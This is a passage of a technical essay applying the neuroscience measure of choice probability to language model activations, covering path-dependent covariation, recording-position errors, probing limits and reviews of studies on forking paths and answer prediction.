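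## How does covariation return at later tokens?

Once the network has processed the drawn token, runs that drew different tokens have different prefixes, so their units can have different values. A unit can then covary with an answer the model gives later, because the earlier draws affect both the unit's value and the probability of that answer.

### The forward pass after the choice

In the earlier example, the model answered "left" on 690 of 1,000 runs of the same prompt and "right" on 310. On the next pass, the input is the prompt followed by one of these two tokens. The calculation is still deterministic, so a unit at the new token's position can take only two values, one for each answer.

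Suppose the unit's value is 2.2 after "left" and 1.9 after "right". The value is higher on the "left" run in all 213,900 pairs, so the choice probability is 1. If "right" gave the higher value, the choice probability would be 0, and if the two values were equal, it would be 0.5. The size of the gap does not matter, so these are the only possible results.

Later tokens cannot affect units at the prompt's positions, so these units keep the same values and their choice probability remains 0.5 for this answer and for anything the model writes later.

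Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that if training starts from random weights, two different tokens after the same prefix produce different vectors at the new position with probability one. One can still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem concerns whole vectors, so a single unit can still have the same value after both tokens. For example, a neuron that is silent after both "left" and "right" has a choice probability of 0.5.

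A choice probability of 1 at this position reveals very little about the network, because the theorem also holds before any training and the lookup table alone can separate the two answers. The draw caused the difference in the unit, whereas Britten and colleagues took their neurons to be influencing the choice. Brains may also contain activity that follows from a choice. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, found that choice-related signals dominated the apparent stimulus tuning of neurons in area VIP. They needed a statistical analysis to separate these signals from sensory ones, but in a language model the order of the calculation shows whether the activity or the choice came first.

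The results of 0, 0.5 and 1 require each answer to correspond to a single token. Suppose the model writes "left" on 400 runs, where the unit's value is 2, "Left" on 200 runs, where it is 0, and "right" on 400 runs, where it is 1. If the experimenter counts both spellings of "left" as the same answer and pairs each of those runs with each "right" run, the unit is higher on the left-answer run in two thirds of the pairs, so the choice probability is 0.67.

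### The indexing error

The network's activity at each position produces the logits for the next token. If a prompt has 12 tokens, the activity at position 12 determines the probability of each answer, and the sampled answer becomes token 13. An experimenter who records at position 13 is measuring units that have already received the choice as input.

This mistake is easy to make because researchers often generate all the texts first, then run each finished text through the network once to record its activity at every position. It then seems natural to look up the activity "at the answer", where thousands of units appear to predict the choice perfectly.

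Choice probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, even in the first layer, suggest that activity was recorded at the wrong position. Researchers can check this by swapping the answer token in the saved text and running the network again. The swap doesn't affect activity at the decision token, so if the recorded values change by more than rounding error, they come from the wrong position.

The correct position also depends on how the tokenizer splits text. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tests whether models work out intermediate values in arithmetic problems. The model's tokenizer treats the space before a digit as a separate token, so the study reads the activity at that space when the model answers without written reasoning.

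A related error can occur even with the right index if the model has stated its answer earlier in the text. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a classifier to predict whether a model's answer to a logic question would be correct, using the model's activity on the text before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER". An audit found that the correct conclusion already appeared before that line in 56% of the answers. The classifier might have relied on these stated conclusions, so Kirin repeated the test using only the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

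### From two values to many

Each further draw splits the runs again. Ten draws, each between two tokens, can produce 1,024 different prefixes, and by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, these almost surely all produce different vectors at the last position. A unit's values across runs then become graded, like a neuron's spike counts.

Suppose the model follows "left" or "right" with either a full stop or a comma, each with probability one half, and we record a unit at the punctuation mark.

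| Text so far | Unit's value |
|---|---|
| left. | 3 |
| left, | 1 |
| right. | 2 |
| right, | 0 |

A random "left" run has a value of 3 or 1, and a random "right" run has 2 or 0. The "left" value is higher in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the unit's choice probability for the first token is 0.75. The punctuation weakens the association just as noise in a neuron would.

### An answer after written reasoning

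Models often write some reasoning before they answer, so the prefix at the decision step differs between runs even though the prompt is the same.

Let S be the prefix at the decision step, h(S) the unit's value, and p(S) the probability that the next token is "yes". Let D be 1 when the sampler draws "yes" and 0 when it draws "no". The law of total covariance divides the covariance between the unit and the answer into an average covariance within prefixes and a covariance between the averages for different prefixes:

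Cov(h, D) = E[Cov(h, D | S)] + Cov(E[h | S], E[D | S]).

Within any one prefix, the unit is constant, so the first term is zero. In the second term, the unit's average for a prefix is h(S), and the average of D is p(S). This leaves

Cov(h, D) = Cov(h(S), p(S)).

All of the covariance therefore comes from prefixes that differ in both the unit's value and the probability of "yes". We can call this path-dependent covariation, because it depends on which tokens were sampled earlier.

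Suppose we ask a model whether a picnic will go ahead. It first writes "The forecast is dry" or "The forecast is wet", with equal probability, and then answers "yes" or "no". At the decision step, a unit's value is 1 after "dry" and 0 after "wet". The probability of "yes" is 0.8 after "dry" and 0.4 after "wet". The expected counts from 1,000 runs are as follows.

| Earlier token | Unit's value | Runs ending in "yes" | Runs ending in "no" |
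|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 1 | 400 | 100 |
| wet | 0 | 200 | 300 |

There are 600 × 400 = 240,000 ways to pair a "yes" run with a "no" run. The unit is higher on the "yes" run in 400 × 300 = 120,000 of these pairs and equal on both runs in 400 × 100 + 200 × 300 = 100,000. Counting each tie as half, the choice probability is 170,000/240,000, or 0.71. Within the "dry" runs alone, or the "wet" runs alone, every pair is a tie, so the choice probability is 0.5.

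The formula gives a covariance of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.10. If the probability of "yes" were 0.6 after both words, or if the unit had the same value after both, the covariance would be zero.

This is similar to the earlier example of pooling two prompts, except that the sampler generates part of the stimulus during the run instead of the experimenter choosing it all beforehand. A modest effect of the earlier token is enough to match the average choice probability in MT. If "yes" had a probability of 0.55 after "dry" and 0.45 after "wet", the unit's choice probability would be 0.55.

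The final draw of "yes" or "no" still adds decision noise, contributing 0.20 of the 0.24 variance of D. The difference between the prefixes contributes the other 0.04. In longer reasoning, most of the variance may come from the prefixes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, note that the last few tokens of a response are often nearly certain given the text before them. If the probability of "yes" were 0.99 after one prefix and 0.01 after the other, the prefixes would account for 96% of the variance, and the choice probability would be 0.99.

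An experimenter can remove the noise of the final draw by computing p(S) from the logits on each run. In the picnic example, the unit's correlation with the sampled answer is 0.41, but its correlation with the probability of "yes" is 1. Using p(S) is also more practical than comparing answers within each prefix, because after a few hundred tokens of reasoning almost every run has a unique prefix.

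Even a seemingly irrelevant change of wording usually changes the odds slightly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* shows only that different prefixes lead to different vectors, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to next-token probabilities. Both results treat the network's values as exact real numbers, but a computer may round away a small enough difference.

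When one question is repeated, a unit recorded before the first random token still has a choice probability of 0.5 for the final answer. Activity recorded that early can predict answers across different questions, because each question has its own activity and its own odds of each answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for instance, compares different questions and uses a model's activity at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" to predict whether the final answer will be "yes" or "no".

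Activity recorded midway through the reasoning also can't predict later draws beyond the odds set by the text so far. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well a model's activity predicted the next eight tokens. The true token was among the five best guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined further ahead.

### Does the activity contain anything that the text lacks?

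Since a unit's value is a function of the prefix, it cannot contain more information about the answer than the prefix does. Information theorists call this rule the data-processing inequality:

I(D; h(S)) ≤ I(D; S),

where I is mutual information. In the picnic example, our uncertainty about the answer is 0.97 bits. If we read the word "dry" or "wet", it falls to 0.85 bits on average, so the text provides 0.12 bits. The unit provides the same 0.12 bits, and reading it as well as the text adds nothing.

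*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied this inequality to probing, which means training a small model to predict some property from a network's activity. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, call its conclusion unintuitive. Under mild conditions, a network's activity contains exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence, which seems to make probing pointless.

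They answer that mutual information describes what an ideal reader could extract. A real reader has limited data and may not know what to look for, so processing can help. For example, a calculation written out in 200 tokens determines a running total. A reader that only counts words could not work out the total, but it could use the total immediately if one of the network's units stored it. Activity can also lead to worse predictions than no input at all. With very little data, Pimentel and Cotterell's probes predicted grammatical labels less well from the many numbers produced by BERT, an earlier language model, than from the overall frequency of each label.

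*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to measure this advantage, by comparing how well a probe predicts from a baseline alone with how well it predicts when it also has the network's activity. If the baseline is a summary of the text, an improvement means that the probe can extract some information more easily from the activity than from the summary.

Such an improvement does not imply hidden information, though it is easy to think so. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. A probe on the activity after the first step of reasoning had an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read the text of that step. They describe the gap as invisible in the text, but the problem and the first step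 together determine the activity exactly, so the gap must come from what the classifier failed to extract or never received. The classifier relied on word frequencies and read the step without the problem.

Kirin's results depend heavily on which classifier reads the text. On the 48-token test, the probe scored 0.758, a word-frequency classifier scored 0.641, and a fine-tuned language model that read the same tokens scored 0.770. The language model's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labeled each response by its first answer instead of its last, but the model again matched the probe on a second set of questions that used the new labels from the start.

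A probe that outperforms a text classifier shows only that it does better than that particular classifier. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) interprets its own comparison this way and states that it does not test whether the text lacks the information.

### Carrying the influence or marking the path

In the picnic example, two explanations fit the unit's choice probability of 0.71. The unit might carry the influence of the word "dry" forward to the answer, or it might respond to the word's first letter, which no later calculation uses, while other units carry the influence. In both cases, its value would be 1 after "dry" and 0 after "wet".

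The sampler chose the word at random, so the runs amount to a randomized experiment on the word. They show that writing "dry" instead of "wet" raises the probability of "yes" from 0.4 to 0.8. The runs can't isolate any effect of the unit, because the rest of the network's activity changed with the word too.

The experimenter can test the unit by forcing the model to write one of the words, setting the unit to the value it would have had after the other word, and reading the probability of "yes" from the logits.

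| Forced word | Unit's value | P("yes") if the unit carries all of the influence | P("yes") if the unit only marks the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 1 (unchanged) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| dry | set to 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| wet | 0 (unchanged) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| wet | set to 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A unit might also carry only part of the influence. If it carried half, measured in log-odds, setting it to 0 after "dry" would lower the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.62.

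The effect of a word is harder to isolate in longer texts. Runs that contain "dry" may also be more likely to contain "July" than "April" earlier in the text, and the month could affect the answer by itself. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the text before a token fixed, forcing each likely alternative in turn, and generating many continuations from each.

Many tokens may also separate the unit from the answer. If an experimenter changes a unit early in the reasoning and lets the model continue, the model may write different text, which then changes the answer. The experimenter can exclude this route with teacher forcing, which means feeding the network the same tokens with and without the intervention and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. Any difference then comes directly through the network's stored activity, whereas free generation also includes the influence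 of new text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses teacher forcing to keep sampling variability out of its measurements.

The two measurements could differ greatly for early tokens. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) suppressed one step of a model's written reasoning and measured how much the token probabilities in later steps changed. The effect was large for the next step and fell sharply with distance. The paper describes this as consistent with a chain in which each early step mainly affects the steps near it. If the model writes "dry" and then "so the grass will be fine", most of the influence of "dry" on the answer may pass through the second phrase. A unit at the word "dry" would then have little direct effect on the answer, even if the word had a large total effect.

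The choice of outcome measure also matters. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes an experiment that adds a steering vector to the activity at every token of a reasoning step and counts how often the model's answer changes. If the model always gives its most probable answer, this count stays the same when the probability of "yes" falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

An intervention that fails is weaker evidence than one that works. Yuan and colleagues tried to improve a model's reasoning by changing its activity, and concluded that the signal their probe detected was diagnostic and not causal, or in our terms, that it only marked the path. When they blended activity from a correct solution into a new attempt in equal parts, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to 0%. But activity from one text may not fit another, so the drop could reflect general disruption and does not show that the signal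 has no influence. Subtracting the probe's direction, a gentler intervention, raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47% at both strengths they tested, on problems it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The smaller model did not improve. The signal may therefore still have some causal effect.

### Do earlier choices explain choice probability in monkeys?

A monkey's earlier choices could play the same role as the word "dry". If the last choice affects both a neuron's firing and the next choice, that firing and the next choice will be associated even if nothing links them within the trial. Lueckmann, Macke and Nienborg (2018) tested this in *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* with recordings of 75 neurons in V2, an area of visual cortex, from two monkeys. The monkeys viewed a pattern of dots for two seconds and judged whether a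 central disk was in front of its surroundings or behind them. On some trials the pattern contained no consistent signal, and the monkeys received a reward at random half the time.

On these trials, the previous choice predicted the current one better (area under the ROC curve 0.609) than the neuron did (0.564). The monkeys tended to switch sides, perhaps because they had learned that the correct answer alternated slightly more often than not. Earlier events also predicted the neurons' spike counts better than the current choice did. Predictions based on the previous choice, the previous correct target and whether the monkey had received a reward correlated with the counts at 0.159, compared with 0.126 for predictions based on the current choice. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore thought that history was, in principle, strong enough to account for the whole association.

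They subtracted from each spike count the part they could predict from these earlier events, then recalculated the choice probabilities. Across neurons, the new values correlated with the old ones at 0.837, and their average was still significantly above one half. The equivalent step for a language model is to subtract a unit's average value for each prefix. In the picnic example, this leaves zero on every run, so the choice probability is 0.5.

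Lueckmann and colleagues used simulations to check that their method could have detected an effect of history. When the simulated association came only from the previous trial, removing history reduced the average choice probability to about 0.5, and the choice probabilities before and after removal were almost uncorrelated. When the association arose within the trial, the correlation was 0.78 for a feedforward model and 0.68 for a feedback model. Their method removed only linear effects of the preceding trial, but in sessions with enough data, adding the trial before that did not significantly improve predictions of the monkeys' choices.

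The result is hard to reconcile with simple feedback accounts. If sensory neurons received feedback from the quantity that determines the decision, that feedback should have included the influence of earlier choices. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest that the brain may combine the sensory evidence at one stage, which sends feedback to the sensory neurons, and add the influence of past choices at a later stage.

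## What have experiments on branching text and hidden activity found?

Experiments have found that a single sampled token can change a language model's final answer, and that activity recorded partway through the reasoning can predict the answer, sometimes even between runs of the same question. Path-dependent covariation requires earlier tokens to change the odds of the answer and units' activity to vary with those tokens. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately, and nobody appears to have measured choice probability for the individual units of a language model.

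### How often does one token change the answer?

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on seven tasks with about 30 questions each. The model first wrote one response to each question, called the base path. At every token in the base path, the researchers listed up to ten tokens that each had at least a 5% probability of appearing there. The model then wrote 30 new endings after each listed token, and a second model extracted the final answers. This took about a million tokens per question.

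The result is a distribution of final answers at every position in the text. For one question, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common until token 34, where the base path named Mia Sara instead. Almost every ending after that point gave Mia Sara, but if the model wrote "Robin" at token 34, the distribution was completely different.

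To detect such changes automatically, Bigelow and colleagues calculated how far the distribution at each position was from the distribution at the start. They then tested whether one straight line or several lines with sudden jumps between them better described this distance. They counted a question as having a change if the probability of at least one jump was 90% or more.

They also estimated a survival rate, the chance that a run reaches the end without drawing a token that drastically changes the distribution of answers. With two possible answers, their threshold for a drastic change corresponds to a shift from an even split to about 92% against 8%. If h is the total probability of the tokens at one position that would cause such a change, the survival rate is normally the product of (1 − h) over all positions. The paper prints a different formula, which would make survival rise along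 the text, whereas the plotted curves fall.

| Task | Questions with a sudden change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Linked facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story | 7% | 0.27 |

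The coin-flip task had no sudden changes, but its survival rate was only 0.20. Both can occur together because an alternative token that is absent from the base path can redirect the answer without affecting that path. Survival is the more relevant measure for path-dependent covariation, since repeated runs would sometimes draw those alternatives.

The estimates may be less reliable than they look because Bigelow and colleagues weighted each sampled ending by its probability, although probable endings already appear more often in a sample. Suppose one ending with a probability of 0.5 leads to "yes", and five endings with a probability of 0.1 each lead to "no". The true chance of "yes" is 0.5, but weighting a large random sample this way would give about 0.83. Long endings differ much more in probability than these do, so one or two of the 30 sampled endings could largely determine the estimate.

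### The highest choice probability a unit could have

Bigelow and colleagues did not record any units, but a distribution of answers limits how well any unit could predict the choice. Let p(S) be the probability that a run with prefix S will eventually answer "yes". Take two random runs with prefixes S₁ and S₂. The probability that only the first ends in "yes" is p(S₁)(1 − p(S₂)), and the probability that only the second does is p(S₂)(1 − p(S₁)). The first probability is larger whenever p(S₁) > p(S₂), so no function of the prefix can rank the runs better than p(S).

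A unit recorded at the end of the prefix is such a function. Subtracting one chance from the other leaves p(S₁) − p(S₂), which gives the limit

CP ≤ ½ + E|p(S₁) − p(S₂)| / (4p̄(1 − p̄)),

where p̄ is the overall probability of "yes". For a unit that is more active before "no", the choice probability can fall below one half by the same amount.

In the picnic example, two random runs contain different words half the time, and when they do, their values of p(S) differ by 0.4. The average difference is therefore 0.2. Since p̄ is 0.6, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2/0.96 = 0.71, which the unit reached.

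The limit is 0.5 at the last prompt token, where every run has the same prefix. The limit would be close to 1 just after "Mia" or "Robin" among runs that share the text before token 34 of the actress question.

### Replacing whole sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled sentences instead of tokens. They used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a model trained to write long reasoning, and chose ten difficult mathematics questions that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each question they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences. They kept the text before a given sentence fixed, generated 100 endings with the original sentence and 100 without it, and compared the answers. They counted only replacement sentences that differed in meaning from the original.

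In the resampling experiments, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt changed the answers more, on average, than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, found the largest effects for calculations. The results differ because a calculation may supply the answer even though an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost inevitable. Resampling is better suited to studying path-dependent covariation, which depends on the answer the model would give if it continued.

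This is a randomized experiment on the text, like the comparison of "dry" with "wet" in the picnic example, and it cannot isolate the effect of a unit.

*Thought Branches* (2025) points out that an idea may reappear later in the reasoning after an experimenter replaces the sentence that expresses it. It therefore also measures the effect of keeping the idea out of the whole text. This better tests whether the answer depends on the idea, but replacing the sentence once is closer to ordinary repeated runs, where the idea can return.

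Bogdan and colleagues also intervened on the network. They kept the text the same, blocked later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measured how the probabilities of those tokens changed. In 19 of the 20 solutions, sentences with larger effects on later ones by this method also tended to have larger effects by resampling. The average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling includes effects that pass through new text. Blocking also cuts off every unit at the sentence's positions, so it does not show which units mattered.

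### Can activity predict the distribution of answers?

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (*Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, 2025) used the forking-paths method to estimate the distribution of final answers at each token of Llama 3.2 3B's responses to ten algebra questions. They then trained a linear probe to predict this distribution from the model's hidden activity at the same token. Predicting the distribution avoids the noise of a single sampled answer.

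The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual distributions, which is zero when they match. The probe's error was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. A probe on the activity of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, given the same text, had an error of 0.19.

Zur and colleagues suggest that Llama's activity may contain information about its future answers that isn't in the text. But the text determines that activity exactly, so the gap between the probes on Llama and Gemma shows only that the information was easier to extract from Llama. The probe on Gemma had to learn Llama's tendencies from a small number of examples.

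Their test also held out token positions rather than separate runs. The distribution of answers often stays nearly the same for many tokens, so a probe could do well by detecting that a test token came from the same part of the text as certain training tokens. If the probability of "yes" rose halfway through a response, a unit that merely counted tokens would correlate with it along the text. At any one position, however, the unit would have the same value on every run, so its choice probability would be 0.5.

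A second experiment was closer to the design that Britten and colleagues used with monkeys. Zur and colleagues took 500 runs of a question that ended in one answer and 500 that ended in any other, and subtracted the average activity of one group from that of the other at the same token position. In one example, the resulting direction classified about 80% of held-out runs correctly. If the groups were equally common and their values normally distributed with equal spread, a unit defined by this direction would have a choice probability of about 0.88. But this result comes from around token 200, near the end of the response. The final answer had probably already appeared in the text by then, so the unit could be responding to that.

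They then used this direction to steer the model from different points in its response, generating ten continuations from each. Steering worked best where the target answer was still fairly probable, with an average correlation of 0.64 over four questions. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering is most effective before the model has committed to an answer. However, a fixed change in log-odds would produce much the same pattern, because it changes a probability most when that probability is near one half. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises 0.01 only to 0.07. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model represents the other continuations it could have produced.

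### Predicting one answer across different questions

Other studies predict whether a single response is correct. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples for each pairing of model and problem set. Half of the examples had correct answers. Before the model had written anything, a probe on its activity at the last prompt token predicted correctness with 60% to 76% accuracy. BERT, given only the text, was 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points less accurate. With 1,000 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance.

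The probe could predict the result from activity recorded before the first token was generated because it compared different questions, some harder than others. The models answered each question once, at temperature zero, so the study did not measure variation between runs of the same question.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested six reasoning models on mathematics and logic problems. These models often propose several answers before settling on one, and a probe of their hidden activity predicted whether each intermediate answer was correct. The area under the ROC curve was mostly above 0.7, and it exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the passage leading to an answer and peaked at 79%.

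Zhang and colleagues compared the probe with one trained on a model that does not write long reasoning, which cannot show whether a classifier reading the text would have done as well. They also used the probe to decide when to stop the reasoning, and this cut the number of tokens by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. The probe can be useful for this even if the activity it reads has no influence on the answer.

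The choice of text reader affects what a comparison shows. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) asks another language model to read part of the reasoning and predict the final answer, but lets it reply "N/A" if the text isn't enough. This discourages the reader from solving the problem itself, which is sensible when testing whether the written reasoning reveals a commitment to an answer. But a test of how well the text could predict the answer should let the reader solve the problem, because the network also has the question in its prefix.

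### Comparing answers to the same question

Kirin came closest to measuring choice probability before the model had stated an answer. It sampled four responses to each of 1,164 logic questions from a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. It then paired correct and incorrect responses to the same question and compared a probe's scores for them after 48 tokens. The correct response had the higher score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). If we treat the probe's score as a unit's activity and correctness as the choice, this is a choice probability of 0.74.

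The probe averages activity over the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens. The prompt's contribution is the same for both responses in a pair, so the difference in score comes entirely from the sampled tokens. Classifiers given those tokens did about as well as the probe. One based on word frequencies ranked 75% of the pairs correctly, and a fine-tuned language model ranked 72%.

The probe may have been detecting how soon the model would answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, it ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the incorrect response reached its answer first, but only 52% otherwise. Kirin suggests that the model may sometimes hurry toward a wrong answer. The effect was not clearly present on school mathematics problems, where the probe ranked 53% correctly, or in another version of the model, where it ranked 57% correctly. Both intervals included 50%.

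Yuan and colleagues, whose attempts to improve reasoning by changing hidden activity mostly failed, made a similar comparison with five solutions to each of 50 mathematics problems. Depending on the model, 13 to 24 problems had both correct and incorrect solutions. The average probe scores of the correct and incorrect solutions differed by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations according to the paper's table, but by 0.55 to 0.83 according to its text. If the scores were normally distributed, the table's figures would correspond to choice probabilities of about 0.54 to 0.69. However, the probe was designed to read activity at the end of a complete solution, after the model had stated its answer.

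### Measuring choice probability for individual units

The designs differ in which texts they compare, what they predict and how they test causation.

| Study | Texts compared | Outcome | Comparison for the probe | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues | Same text up to one token | Distribution | No probe | Replace a token |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Same text up to one sentence | Distribution | No answer probe | Replace a sentence or block attention |
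| Zur and colleagues | Positions within a response | Distribution | Another model reading the text | Steering |
| Kirin | Responses to the same question | One answer | Text classifiers | Steering and others |
| Yuan and colleagues | Responses to the same question | One answer | Text classifier | Steering and patching |
| Afzal and colleagues | Different questions | One answer | BERT reading the text | Stop reasoning early |
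| Zhang and colleagues | Answers pooled across questions | One answer | Model without long reasoning | Stop reasoning early |

An experimenter could measure choice probability directly with a question that an open model answers "yes" or "no" about equally often after roughly 50 tokens of reasoning. They would generate 2,000 runs with batch-invariant kernels and record every unit's activity at the last prompt token, the end of the first sentence and the decision step.

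Two earlier results can be used to check the recordings. Every unit at the last prompt token should have a choice probability of exactly 0.5, and swapping the answer token in a saved text should not change the activity at the decision step.

The logits give p(S) directly at the decision step, but at the end of the first sentence the experimenter would need to estimate it by generating many endings from each prefix. With 100 endings per prefix, the error in p(S) would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. Even if the first sentence had no effect on the answer, this error would raise the calculated limit on choice probability from 0.5 to about 0.56. Generating 1,000 endings for each of 200 prefixes would reduce the false increase to about 0.02. This would take about ten million tokens, roughly as many as Bigelow and colleagues used for ten questions.

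Testing many units would also produce false positives. With 2,000 evenly split runs, the standard error of a choice probability is about 0.013. Among 10,000 independent units with no real association, the highest estimate would typically be about 0.55, the same as the average in MT. The experimenter should therefore select units using half of the runs and measure their choice probabilities in the other half. Comparing the selected units with a classifier trained on the text of the same prefixes would show whether they predict the answer better than the words do.

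Finally, the experimenter would patch each selected unit with its value from another run, as in the picnic example, and compare the resulting change in the probability of "yes" with the unit's choice probability. This would show whether the units that best predict the answer also influence it.
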